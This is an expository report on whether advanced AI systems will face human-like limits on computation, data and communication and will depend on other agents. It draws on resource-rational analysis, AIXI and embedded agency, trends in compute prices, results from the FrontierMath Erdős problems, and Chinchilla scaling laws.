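# Will advanced AI systems live under human-like limits and among others?

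## The assumption and the human case behind it

Humans each think with one brain, learn from a single lifetime of experience, pass on what they know by talking and writing, and rely on other people for nearly everything they get done. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), cognitive science and philosophy disagree about whether advanced AI systems will work under comparable conditions. The disagreement matters because many forecasts rest on an answer that the forecasters haven't argued for. If that answer is wrong, the forecast is unsupported, even if the rest of the reasoning is sound. For example, anyone who expects AI systems to keep their promises because promise-breakers run out of partners is assuming that the systems will need partners. Expecting an AI system to pursue one goal with perfect consistency likewise means assuming that it can do all the computation this requires.

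Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that the human brain works under tight constraints on size, energy, speed and memory, and that some or all of these need not apply to an artificial system. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, hold that intelligence is social in both people and machines. These positions are compatible because the first concerns a mind's resources and the second its relations with others. A future system could easily be free of some or all of the brain's constraints and still be social.

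Most of the AI systems in question are large language models or are built on them. Such a model is a program that stores what it has learned in a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It learns by predicting text, which it receives as tokens (words or fragments of words). Training compute is the computation used once to produce the model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the finished model runs, including any reasoning it writes out before it answers. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own context and task. A great many instances can use the same set of parameters at the same time.

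### Three limits on human minds

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) gives the fullest argument that human conditions explain human thought. Griffiths borrowed a method from the vision scientist David Marr and others, which is to find the abstract problem a mind has to solve, work out the ideal solution, and use it to explain what people do. Earlier researchers had applied the method to single abilities such as categorisation or causal learning. Griffiths asked what all human problems have in common, and answered that people face every one of them with limited time, computation and means of communication.

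Human lives are short, so people have little data to learn from. They have to learn some things fast to survive, and anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have lived to collect them. The length of a life also determines how long exploring is worthwhile. New information is more useful when there is more time left to use it, so people should explore while young and exploit what they know later, and a longer-lived species should explore for longer. A whole human life holds well under a million hours of experience. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, learned from over 400 billion tokens, which Griffiths equates to one person talking without a break for more than 5,000 years. At his rate of 150 words a minute, someone who listened to speech for a million hours would hear 9 billion words, less than a fortieth of what GPT-3 took in.

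A learner with so little data needs a good inductive bias, which is whatever leads a learner to one conclusion over another apart from the data. A robot that finds out how to move its joints by trial and error relies on data; a gazelle that runs shortly after birth relies on inductive bias. For an engineer the quantity of data is mostly a matter of budget, and buying more has often worked better than designing a cleverer bias. People have no such option. Their biases come in part from evolution, and Griffiths compares the arrangement to metalearning, a technique for teaching machines to learn quickly. In one popular version a neural network begins every task t from the same initial weights θ and takes a single learning step on that task:

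φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

Here Lₜ is the network's error on the task and α sets the size of the step. An outer loop adjusts θ to minimise the sum of the errors Lₜ(φₜ) that remain after the step. The outer loop corresponds to evolution and the inner step to learning within a lifetime. Tuning θ this way makes sense only if the inner step has little data, so the bias is a response to scarce data.

The limit on computation leads people to break hard problems into parts, set subgoals and reuse partial solutions, because they cannot enlarge their brains to solve them. Griffiths argues that subgoals result from limited computation and are not a necessary part of intelligence, since a planner with enough computation could search all the way to the final goal. Go experts have found some moves by AI programs alien because the programs choose them for a probable small advantage many steps later, and no nearer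 aim explains them.

His best illustration is the Rubik's cube. Researchers have used a great deal of computation to establish that no starting position needs more than 20 moves. The shortest solutions form a gigantic lookup table with little structure that anyone could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences, aim at intermediate targets such as completing one side, and could write the whole method down in a short booklet. Although 50 moves is more than twice the maximum needed, the method is sensible for someone who has to remember it, which makes it an example of what researchers call resource rationality.

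The third limit is that people cannot transfer their experience directly to one another, and Griffiths traces a large part of culture to it. If people could pool their minds, limits on time and computation would matter much less. A system that had already transferred its experience to another copy would lose little if it were destroyed. Teachers help by choosing the best examples for learners who will see only a few. Language is the closest people can get to copying information from one brain to another, and writing preserves that information after the writer dies. Institutions such as corporations and scientific journals let some people specialise while others use the results.

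Griffiths also describes how a group can reason better than any of its members. If each person holds a single hypothesis, and each new generation prefers to learn from those whose hypotheses best explained the evidence, the share of people who hold each hypothesis will approximate the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to it. Statisticians use the same procedure, called a particle filter, to divide a large inference among many small processors.

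Griffiths concludes that AI systems free of some of these limits may lack the traits that the limits produced in people, though they would still be intelligent in a different way. Machines that face all three limits at once might come to resemble people. His example is an autonomous space probe with little power and a slow, narrow link to Earth.

The inference that a limit produces a trait is persuasive, but the inference that a system without the limit will lack the trait is a good deal weaker, as Griffiths's cautious wording allows. One reason is that even systems with abundant computation benefit from using it efficiently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google DeepMind of how AI might develop past the human level, points out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, however much computation one adds.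 Progress in those domains has come from better inductive biases, rules of thumb and shortcuts. So Griffiths's planner that needs no subgoals is possible in principle, but for most problems nobody can build it.

A system can also inherit a trait whose original cause never applied to it. Language models use language fluently because they learned from people who needed it, even though the models' own memory is easy to copy exactly. Genewein and colleagues discuss a related argument by N. Lawrence, who thinks that people have to build deep internal models of one another because they can exchange so little information directly, and that machines with fast input and output may never form such models. They reply that training on human data seems to give AI models a working grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether this is enough.

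Other writers emphasise human limits more than Griffiths does. *Less is More* (2025) treats them as a design principle that favours simplicity. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) treats finding compact, energy-efficient solutions as the hallmark of intelligence in a species as limited as ours. By that standard, the lookup table for the cube shows capability but no intelligence. That may be right, but the table still solves the cube in 20 moves, and a forecaster needs to know what a system will do, whether or not it counts as intelligent.

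### Finite, binding and human-like

In *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?* (The Guardian, 2026), Griffiths wrote more bluntly that AI systems "face none of these constraints". Many people would object that AI systems do have limits. Both sides have a point, because people often confuse three claims. The first is that AI systems are finite. The second is that their limits bind, meaning that relaxing them would change what the systems do. The third is that they bind in the same places as human limits.

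AI systems are certainly finite, but knowing this is almost no help in forecasting. Genewein and colleagues list limits that hold for any intelligent system: the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, the maximum information that fits into a bounded space, and the fact that experiments on living organisms run in real time. They add that such limits seldom allow anyone to predict whether a particular feat is possible.

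Whether a limit constrains a machine depends on the task. Doubling a pocket calculator's memory would not change any of its sums, but giving a chess program two seconds per move instead of one may well change the move it picks. Griffiths himself names settings where human-like limits constrain machines. Data are scarce in particle physics and cosmology, driving and healthcare require timely decisions, and software that adapts to a new user must learn from little data before the user gives up on it. Genewein and colleagues find that today's models have clear practical limitations in continual learning (learning after training has ended), very long tasks and robust planning.

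The claim that AI limits resemble human ones needs its own evidence, and the evidence so far is mixed. The Guardian essay itself includes a counterexample, in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, counted a row of identical letters correctly more often when there were 30 of them than when there were 29. People find the two tasks equally easy. The model received text in tokens, which obscure spelling, and it tended towards answers that are common in its training data, where "30" appears more often than "29". People do not have these limits. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* generalises from such patterns and predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman ability with errors that few humans would make.

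*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that researchers can design tasks that should be hard only for non-human architectures, but it also reports tasks on which both people and language models do worse when they reason in words. Their limits therefore overlap only in part. Anyone who argues that AI systems will behave like people because both are limited has to show that the limit relevant to the behaviour in question is a shared one.

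Griffiths also concludes in the essay that AI will be better than humans in some ways and worse in others. This does not follow from a difference in constraints. Different constraints give a reason to expect AI to use different methods, but those methods might be better than human ones in every way.

The table below lists Carlsmith's figures for the brain next to figures for computers, which he takes mostly from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By his count, computer components cycle some ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and light carries signals about a million times faster than nerves do. These ratios don't measure relative thinking speed, because a model performs a very large number of elementary operations for every token it produces. They do show that the particular limits on human hardware come from biology.

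| Condition | Humans | Current AI systems | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for learning | Under a million hours of experience | Over 400 billion tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 | Griffiths |
| Size and power | About 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, on about 20 watts, inside a skull | Supercomputers can be as large as warehouses | Carlsmith |
| Speed of components | Neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second; signals travel at some hundreds of metres a second | About 2 billion cycles a second; optical signals travel at 300 million metres a second | Carlsmith |
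| Taking in language | Speech at about 150 words a minute | Several books in seconds | Griffiths for humans, Genewein and colleagues for AI |
| Passing on experience | Speech, writing and teaching | Exact copies of code and memory | Griffiths for humans, Genewein and colleagues for AI |

### Three ways of being social

People are social in several ways that always occur together, so there is seldom any reason to distinguish them in humans, but there is in AI systems. A system has a social origin if it learned from the records and judgements of other minds, social surroundings if it acts among other agents, human or artificial, who respond to what it does, and social dependence if it needs the cooperation or tolerance of others to reach its goals. This report calls a system socially embedded if it has all three.

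Today's language models plainly have a social origin. Evans and colleagues describe them as trained on "the accumulated output of human social cognition". But a social origin guarantees neither social surroundings nor dependence on other agents. A language model in charge of Griffiths's space probe, far from Earth and with no other agent in reach, would have the same social origin but no social surroundings. A Go program that has learned only from games against itself is the reverse case, since it had no human teacher but always plays an opponent that answers its moves. A system's need for other agents can also shrink as its abilities grow, even though its origin stays the same. Evidence that a model learned from people is therefore not evidence that it will go on needing them.

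*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, from the University of Western Australia, raises a common objection to talk of superhuman AI. It argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so a machine that outperforms an individual has not necessarily overtaken human intelligence. This seems right as a criticism of tests that compare a model with one person. Carlsmith grants much of the objection, and remarks that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. But he replies that non-human agents can also form groups and use technology. Genewein and colleagues address the objection by reserving "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks.

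Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, makes the stronger claim that general intelligence, whatever it is made of, has collective preconditions, including institutions and ways of transmitting knowledge. Bakshi concedes that humans are the only example. With only one example, it is very hard to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have, and the most developed theory of an ideal agent describes one with no companions.

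### An ideal agent without limits or company

That agent is AIXI, a mathematical definition that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and that nobody could run. It acts step by step in an unknown environment, and after each action it receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate. At the start, it gives simpler environments more weight, and the weight falls exponentially with the length of the shortest program that would produce the environment. It updates these weights by the rules of probability as observations arrive, and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward across all these environments. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because the expected reward of an action already includes any later reward gained from what the action reveals.

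The same weighting yields a measure of intelligence, which Hutter proposed with Shane Legg. In symbols, an agent π scores

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there. No agent scores higher than AIXI, although in any single environment some specialist may beat it.

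AIXI is a useful test of Griffiths's account because it has none of the limits on computation from which he starts. It does not need subgoals or a booklet of tricks for the cube. Yet its method of prediction is the most data-efficient there is, averaged over all computable environments. A system with unlimited computation can therefore learn a great deal from few examples if it has a suitable inductive bias, such as AIXI's preference for simple hypotheses. Scarcity of data explains why people learn quickly, but it does not follow that a system with abundant data must learn slowly.

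AIXI is also alone. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents "dualistic" because they stand outside their environment and exchange only fixed kinds of signal with it. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI assumes that its own policy is fixed and that nothing in the world could overwrite it. A real AI system, however, runs on chips that someone can unplug. AIXI can also model only computable environments and is not itself computable, so it can never represent a world that contains AIXI or a second agent like it. The most direct fix is to let the agent treat its actions as products of the same rules that generate its observations, and the 2025 paper found both positive and negative results for that variant.

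*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that live among others. To predict another agent well, I have to allow for its predictions of me, which in turn allow for my predictions of it, and so on without end. An agent that regards itself as separate from the world has no good way to handle this regress. In the new framework, an agent's hypotheses therefore describe whole universes that include the agent, and it predicts its own next action along with its next observation. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, its predictions converge on the truth, even while the other agents are learning and changing. This condition is hard to satisfy because the hypotheses must cover agents as powerful as the one that holds them. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that no actual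 computer could implement.

The presence of other agents changes what the ideal agent does. Agents may be similar because they share an origin, as instances of one model do, or because they found the same solution to the same task. Describing a universe of similar agents takes a shorter program than describing one of dissimilar agents, so the ideal agent's preference for simplicity already inclines it to expect some similarity. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Classical game theory recommends defection, even when the players are copies of one agent. An embedded agent playing against its copy can reason that the copy will decide as it does. Its own choice is then evidence about the copy's, so it cooperates. Philosophers call this reasoning evidential decision theory and have long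 disputed whether it is rational, because the agent's choice does not cause the copy to do anything.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close over time to an equilibrium in which each plays its best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how similar it is to the others. These beliefs may be mistaken, so the proof does not show that the agents will cooperate. The argument does not depend on scarce computation, so even an agent with unlimited resources has reason to act differently from AIXI once it shares a world with others like itself.

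## Limits on computation

Unlike these ideal agents, any AI system that people can build uses electricity, chip time and waiting time for every step of its reasoning. Whether this changes what the system does depends on how much it would gain from further reasoning. Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, built a general method for explaining human thought by weighing the gain from reasoning against the resources it uses. They assume that people make the best use of limited computation, and ask which ways of thinking would follow. One theory can then cover both the mind's most impressive abilities and its apparent irrationality, because a method that would look careless in an agent with unlimited computation can be the best one available to people.

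### Choosing how hard to think

The simplest version of the rule is to pick the method m with the highest value of

p(m) · V − c(m)

where V is the worth of a right answer, p(m) is the chance that the method finds it, and c(m) is the cost of the computation.

Suppose a right answer is worth $2 and a wrong one is worth nothing. A rule of thumb is right 80% of the time and costs 1 cent to run, so its average net return is $1.60 − $0.01 = $1.59. A search through the possibilities is right 95% of the time but costs 50 cents, so its average net return is $1.90 − $0.50 = $1.40. The rule of thumb is the better choice, even though it is wrong four times as often. If the price of computing falls to a tenth of what it was, the search becomes the better choice, with a net return of $1.85 compared with just under $1.60 for the rule.

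Compared with the rule of thumb, the search adds 30 cents of expected payoff and 49 cents of computing cost, so it becomes the better choice once computing falls below about 61% of its original price. Even at the original price, the search is better when a right answer is worth more than about $3.27. A single system may therefore use a rule of thumb on a small matter and a search on a large one, with the same abilities in both cases.

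The comparison also includes an exhaustive method that is always right and costs $20. The table shows each method's average net payoff at three prices.

| Price of computing | Rule of thumb | Search | Exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $1.59 | $1.40 | −$18.00 |
| One tenth | $1.60 | $1.85 | $0.00 |
| One thousandth | $1.60 | $1.90 | $1.98 |

The exhaustive method removes the last 5% of errors, but those errors cost just 10 cents on average, so it becomes a better choice than the search only when computing costs about 1/195 of what it did at first.

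Time limits computation as well as money. A self-driving car that has half a second to brake cannot use a search that takes ten seconds, however little the search costs. Cheaper computing helps only if it is also faster, or if the system can divide the work among many processors at once.

The formula takes for granted that whoever chooses knows how accurate and how expensive each method is. Finding out also takes computation, and an agent that deliberates at length about how long to deliberate has gained nothing. It also takes for granted that something makes the system sensitive to the cost. A language model does not pay its own electricity bill. It will economise only if its developers trained it to, if its operator caps its budget, or if its designers wrote the cost into its objective. Csaky (2026), in *Artificial Agency Program*, proposes writing it in. At each step t, the agent in this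 proposal would receive

rₜ − λ_O C_O(t) − λ_E C_E(t) − λ_C C_C(t) − λ_M C_M(t)

The reward rₜ measures how much the agent has improved at predicting what it observes. The C terms are the resources it uses for observing, acting, computing and maintaining memory, and each λ sets how heavily one of these counts against the reward. Csaky expects an agent that keeps reallocating its resources among observation, action and deliberation to outperform one that follows a fixed schedule with the same total resources. The hypothesis fails if a well-tuned fixed schedule does equally well, since that would mean reallocating uses as many resources as it saves.

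### How fast computing gets cheaper

If the price of computation falls quickly, a shortcut that makes sense for an AI system this year may not in two years. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors to estimate effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. Each year, hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, investment in hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms do the same work with about a third of the computation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every instance running today there could be ten billion, which is more than the number of people.

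Genewein and colleagues leave investment out when they estimate the cost of a fixed workload, because it pays for more computation but does not make any single calculation cheaper. Improvements in hardware and algorithms together would cut the cost by a factor of 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 each year, and they assume a factor of four. A workload that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years, about $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. At the same rate, the search in the example would overtake the rule of thumb after about four months, and the exhaustive method would overtake the search after just under four years.

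The evidence for these factors is uneven. Computation per dollar has grown at a similar rate for six decades, but researchers have tracked savings in running finished models for less than a decade. Genewein and colleagues point out that multiplying the factors compounds their uncertainties, and that the true rate could be well above or below tenfold. Ability also may not grow in proportion to effective compute. If each gain in ability takes several times as much computation as the last, even exponential growth in computation will produce only steady progress.

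Market prices have fallen by more than a factor of four each year. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, put the fall at a factor of 13. The fall partly reflects competition between sellers, as well as cheaper computation. Gundlach and colleagues also observe that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models, so the cost of frontier work can rise while the price of matching last year's work falls sharply.

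These figures don't show what people pay for a finished piece of work, because a model with a lower price per token may use more tokens to finish. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tried to measure both prices by combining 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model capability built from 4,605 benchmark scores. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 59%. The fall came from new models that could do more for a similar price, while the prices of individual models hardly changed. Half of the fall came in two months, and this quality-adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026.

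Zhu's data do not establish a fall or a rise for completed tasks. The revised version of the paper withdraws an earlier per-task result and replaces it with three estimates. Two point to a rise and one to a fall, and all their intervals include zero. The main difficulty is that the firm Artificial Analysis counted the tokens each model needs for a set of tasks only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The per-task data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's 13-fold figure, so Zhu cannot use them to test it.

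A 40% fall is a factor of about 1.7 a year, far below 13. Part of the gap exists because Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch AI's measure is more useful for predicting when shortcuts will disappear, because a developer who wants a given amount of thinking can buy it from the cheapest model that provides it. But even the cheapest models in Zhu's data fell in price more slowly than the other studies found. A fourfold fall a year is a reasonable middle estimate for work of fixed difficulty, though not one to rely on for ten years.

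### Could a new kind of AI need far less?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the limit could loosen much more abruptly. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) discusses a scenario, popularized by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months, on very little computing hardware. Byrnes expects this to come from a kind of AI not yet invented that will need far less computation than language models. The brain's low power consumption is the obvious reason to think such an AI is possible.

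The natural objection is that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. *Foom & Doom 1* concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely appear many years later than they could have, but lists a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These examples show that people can overlook a good idea for a long time, but they are weak evidence that AI researchers are overlooking one, particularly since far more people are trying to improve AI than ever tried to improve suitcases.

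*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* disputes the premise that current methods are so wasteful. It estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in its first 30 years, and argues that artificial networks trained with this much computation already capture much, though not all, of human intelligence. It also estimates that brains move far more data in and out of memory than the largest training runs up to GPT-4 did. On this view, human-level AI needs about as much training computation as GPT-4, and superintelligence needs far more. If this is right, a method that needs almost no training computation is much less plausible. But the estimate spans a factor of a hundred, and it covers only learning, so it leaves open how little computation a trained system could need to think.

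### Energy, chips and money

Computers could become far more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is known as the Landauer limit. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, puts the switching energy of a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, thousands of times the minimum. He estimates that the brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on about 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation, while information loss alone would require a conventional computer to use about 10⁻¹⁸ joules per arithmetic operation. On these figures, a conventional computer could in principle do about a thousand times as many calculations as the brain with the same energy. Quantum computers and other machines that avoid erasing information could use even less energy per calculation.

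Nobody knows how many arithmetic operations a brain's activity amounts to, so the factor of a thousand is very rough. Takahashi concludes that physics allows an ordinary device to match the brain's computation, but that a conventional computer would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond it. The Landauer limit is therefore a real limit that does not yet constrain computers.

Supply limits computation much sooner. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its research, memory had grown to nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, and demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. When demand exceeds supply,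 sellers can charge more for the same computation even while the technology improves. This may be why Zhu's index stopped falling in 2026, although Zhu's data do not identify the cause.

Shortages of this kind usually encourage construction, and Epoch AI expects that the data centres now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Limited supply is therefore a reason to expect the price of AI thinking to fall unevenly, with pauses and perhaps some increases, rather than stay where it is.

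### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some problems grow faster than any plausible increase in computing power. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. Trying every route is certain to find the answer, but *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, points out that for a couple of hundred cities this would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even on machines millions of times more powerful than today's best supercomputers. A computer using this method would have all the information it needs but not enough time to compute the answer.

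Even the ten-billionfold growth described above makes little difference to such a search. A computer that can just manage to try every route through 20 cities today could handle only 27 after a decade of tenfold yearly growth. Although computing would be far cheaper by then, it would still be sensible to use a shortcut instead of trying every route.

AI systems may still do well on these problems. The figures apply to the method of trying every possible solution, and Genewein and colleagues note that limits of this type often describe the worst case, while approximate methods often do well with far less computation. A salesman, for example, rarely needs the shortest route when one a few per cent longer will do. But exponential growth guarantees that even a very well-equipped system will go on using approximations and making the errors that come with them.

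Cheaper computing also doesn't remove the pressure from rivals. Genewein and colleagues give the example of computer security, where lower prices encourage both attackers and defenders to use much more computation. A company that scans its code twice as thoroughly is no safer if attackers do the same. Its spending on computation may then rise every year even as each calculation becomes cheaper.

Takahashi argues that a moderate lead in computing may not help much in such contests. A system has to predict what another agent will do in order to outmanoeuvre it, and for many problems the computation required grows polynomially or exponentially with the number of variables. He concludes that extra computation generally brings only logarithmic gains, so a system would need an overwhelming advantage to be sure of winning. This conclusion is too strong for polynomial problems. If the computation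 required grows with the square of the number of variables, a hundred times as much computation handles ten times as many variables, which could easily decide a contest. His argument works for exponential problems, provided there is no approximation requiring much less computation that one rival could discover first.

Takahashi also discusses the speed of light, a limit that spending more money cannot relax. A system that spreads its computation over a wide area has to wait for signals to travel between its parts. A signal sent along the Earth's surface to the far side and back takes at least 130 milliseconds, longer than the roughly 100 milliseconds Takahashi gives for a human reaction. A system that must respond faster than this can use only computers near the event and plans it prepared in advance.

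### Open mathematics on a fixed budget

A recent experiment limited the computing budget and working time of five AI models on math problems at the edge of what AI can do. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 problems for their difficulty and interest from the 652 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how the models did with one attempt at each problem, given $300 of computation and 72 hours per attempt. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof.

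Four of the models solved none of the problems. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247. Every other attempt used up its budget. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved three more problems, bringing its total to five. Every successful attempt at those three cost more than $300, with costs ranging from $363 to $1,384. For these problems the budget was very probably a binding limit in the strict sense, although Epoch AI changed other things at the same time and about half of the attempts with larger budgets still failed.

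Astra tried most of the remaining problems two to five times each, and all 172 of these attempts failed. All attempts, successful or not, cost over $220,000 in total, or more than $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on failed attempts, and nobody could have predicted which ones would fail, so a realistic estimate of the cost of thinking hard about an open problem has to include the failures. In terms of the formula, p(m) is small and unknown, and a sensible agent would attempt such a problem only if the answer were very valuable or it had a good way to tell which problems it is likely to solve.

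The prices also include work that mathematicians normally skip. An OpenAI model's earlier solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a result that the paper could cite. Some of the failed attempts may have failed because of the translation into Lean. Results also improved quickly. By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. AI companies have generally disclosed little about the computation behind such results, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from a larger budget and how much from a better model.

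### Do people and models find the same problems hard?

If AI systems and people faced the same limit on computation, they should slow down on the same problems. Researchers can test this with reasoning models, language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. They can roughly measure effort by the number of tokens in a model's reasoning and the time a person takes.

The study that began this debate, by de Varda and colleagues (2025), compared the token counts of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with human reaction times on seven reasoning tasks. The model wrote more on problems that took people longer, both within and across tasks, and five more models showed the same pattern. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which describes that study, reports a similar match in abductive reasoning, which means inferring the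 best explanation for something.

Later evidence is more mixed. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared the time people took on 50 items built on invented words with the number of tokens several reasoning models used on them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but the results as a whole did not support a general match. However, judging an invented word takes little step-by-step reasoning, so there could still be a match on logic puzzles. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) finds that changing a model's reasoning budget does not change how closely its effort follows human effort, and describes token counts as a coarse measure of computation. Other critics doubt that a model's written reasoning reflects the process that produces its answer. De Varda and colleagues have replied that the length of the reasoning can track difficulty even if its content does not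 reflect that process.

Even a dependable correlation would not show that people and models share a limit, because hard problems may need more steps from any solver. Long division takes both a child and a computer longer when the numbers have more digits, but that doesn't mean the computer has a child's working memory. To show a shared limit, researchers would need to find that models also slow down on problems that are hard for people for a specifically human reason.

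It may be more informative to compare when people and reasoning models give up on a problem. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) distinguishes between recognizing that a problem is hard and deciding how long to work on it, and reports that people give up where the models continue. People and models can therefore agree about which problems are difficult and still behave very differently on them. Resource rationality offers a simple explanation. A person who spends an hour on one puzzle loses that hour for everything else, while a model has nothing else to do, so it loses nothing by continuing unless someone penalizes it for the time.

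### Which shortcuts survive

Cheaper computation should remove the shortcuts that people take only because a better method requires slightly too much time or attention. Someone who samples a few dozen contracts out of thousands, or skims a long report, is often saving attention, and the time needed to read everything grows only in proportion to its length. An AI system that can do the full job for a few cents has no reason to skim. Forecasts that depend on AI systems being hurried or careless in this way will soon be outdated. Cheaper computation could also let a system reconsider case by case whether to keep a promise, which people often decide by habit.

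Other shortcuts will remain because the exact method is still infeasible, because a deadline is short, or because a rival also thinks faster. Stored knowledge will also remain useful as long as computation takes any time or energy. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* uses multiplication as an example. A child begins by adding repeatedly, later memorises the table of one-digit products, and then uses the table in a procedure for multiplying longer numbers. Even a computer that could work out the table every time would do better to remember it. According to the paper, intelligent systems in general cope with slow inference this way, doing most of their computation in advance, during learning, and storing the results as reusable patterns.

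As prices fall, users also tend to move on to tasks that were previously too expensive, where the system has to economise again. Astra was short of computation on the Erdős problems with a budget of $300 each, far more than it would need to check an invoice. A forecaster who relies on a shortcut should therefore ask what the better method costs, how that cost grows with the size of the problem, and who pays it.

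More reasoning cannot fix every failure, and long chains of reasoning may introduce new inconsistencies. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that paying for extra reasoning at every use will remain a heavy burden on AI. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls so fast. It agrees with Ord that extra reasoning is often a more efficient use of money than extra reinforcement learning, provided the model can solve the task at all. But it adds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do tasks that no amount of reasoning would have let them do before. On those tasks, the models had been limited by what they had learned.

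## Limits on parameters and data

How much a language model can learn depends mainly on how many parameters it has and how much text it trains on. Researchers usually measure how much it has learned by its loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model's loss is about 2.08 if it always gives the right token a one-in-eight chance, and zero if it always predicts the right token with certainty.

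Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a simple formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, a and b are constants that researchers estimate from the results. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. A/N^a is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text. Such formulas are called scaling laws.

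### More parameters without more data

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered much of the original data from a published graph and estimated the constants again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table applies this version to a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens, and then to larger ones.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Total loss |
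|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.131 |
| 100 billion | 200 billion | 0.072 | 0.153 | 2.042 |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | 0.032 | 0.153 | 2.003 |
| Unlimited | 200 billion | 0 | 0.153 | 1.970 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.955 |

Multiplying the number of parameters by ten divides the parameter term by 2.2 but leaves the data term at 0.153. The loss cannot fall below 1.970 on this amount of text, however large the model. At that point, only more text would improve the model.

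Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens, so the model with a trillion parameters in the third row and the model with 2 trillion tokens in the last row use the same amount. The last model does better because its extra compute goes to both parameters and text. It even does better than a model with unlimited parameters and the original amount of text.

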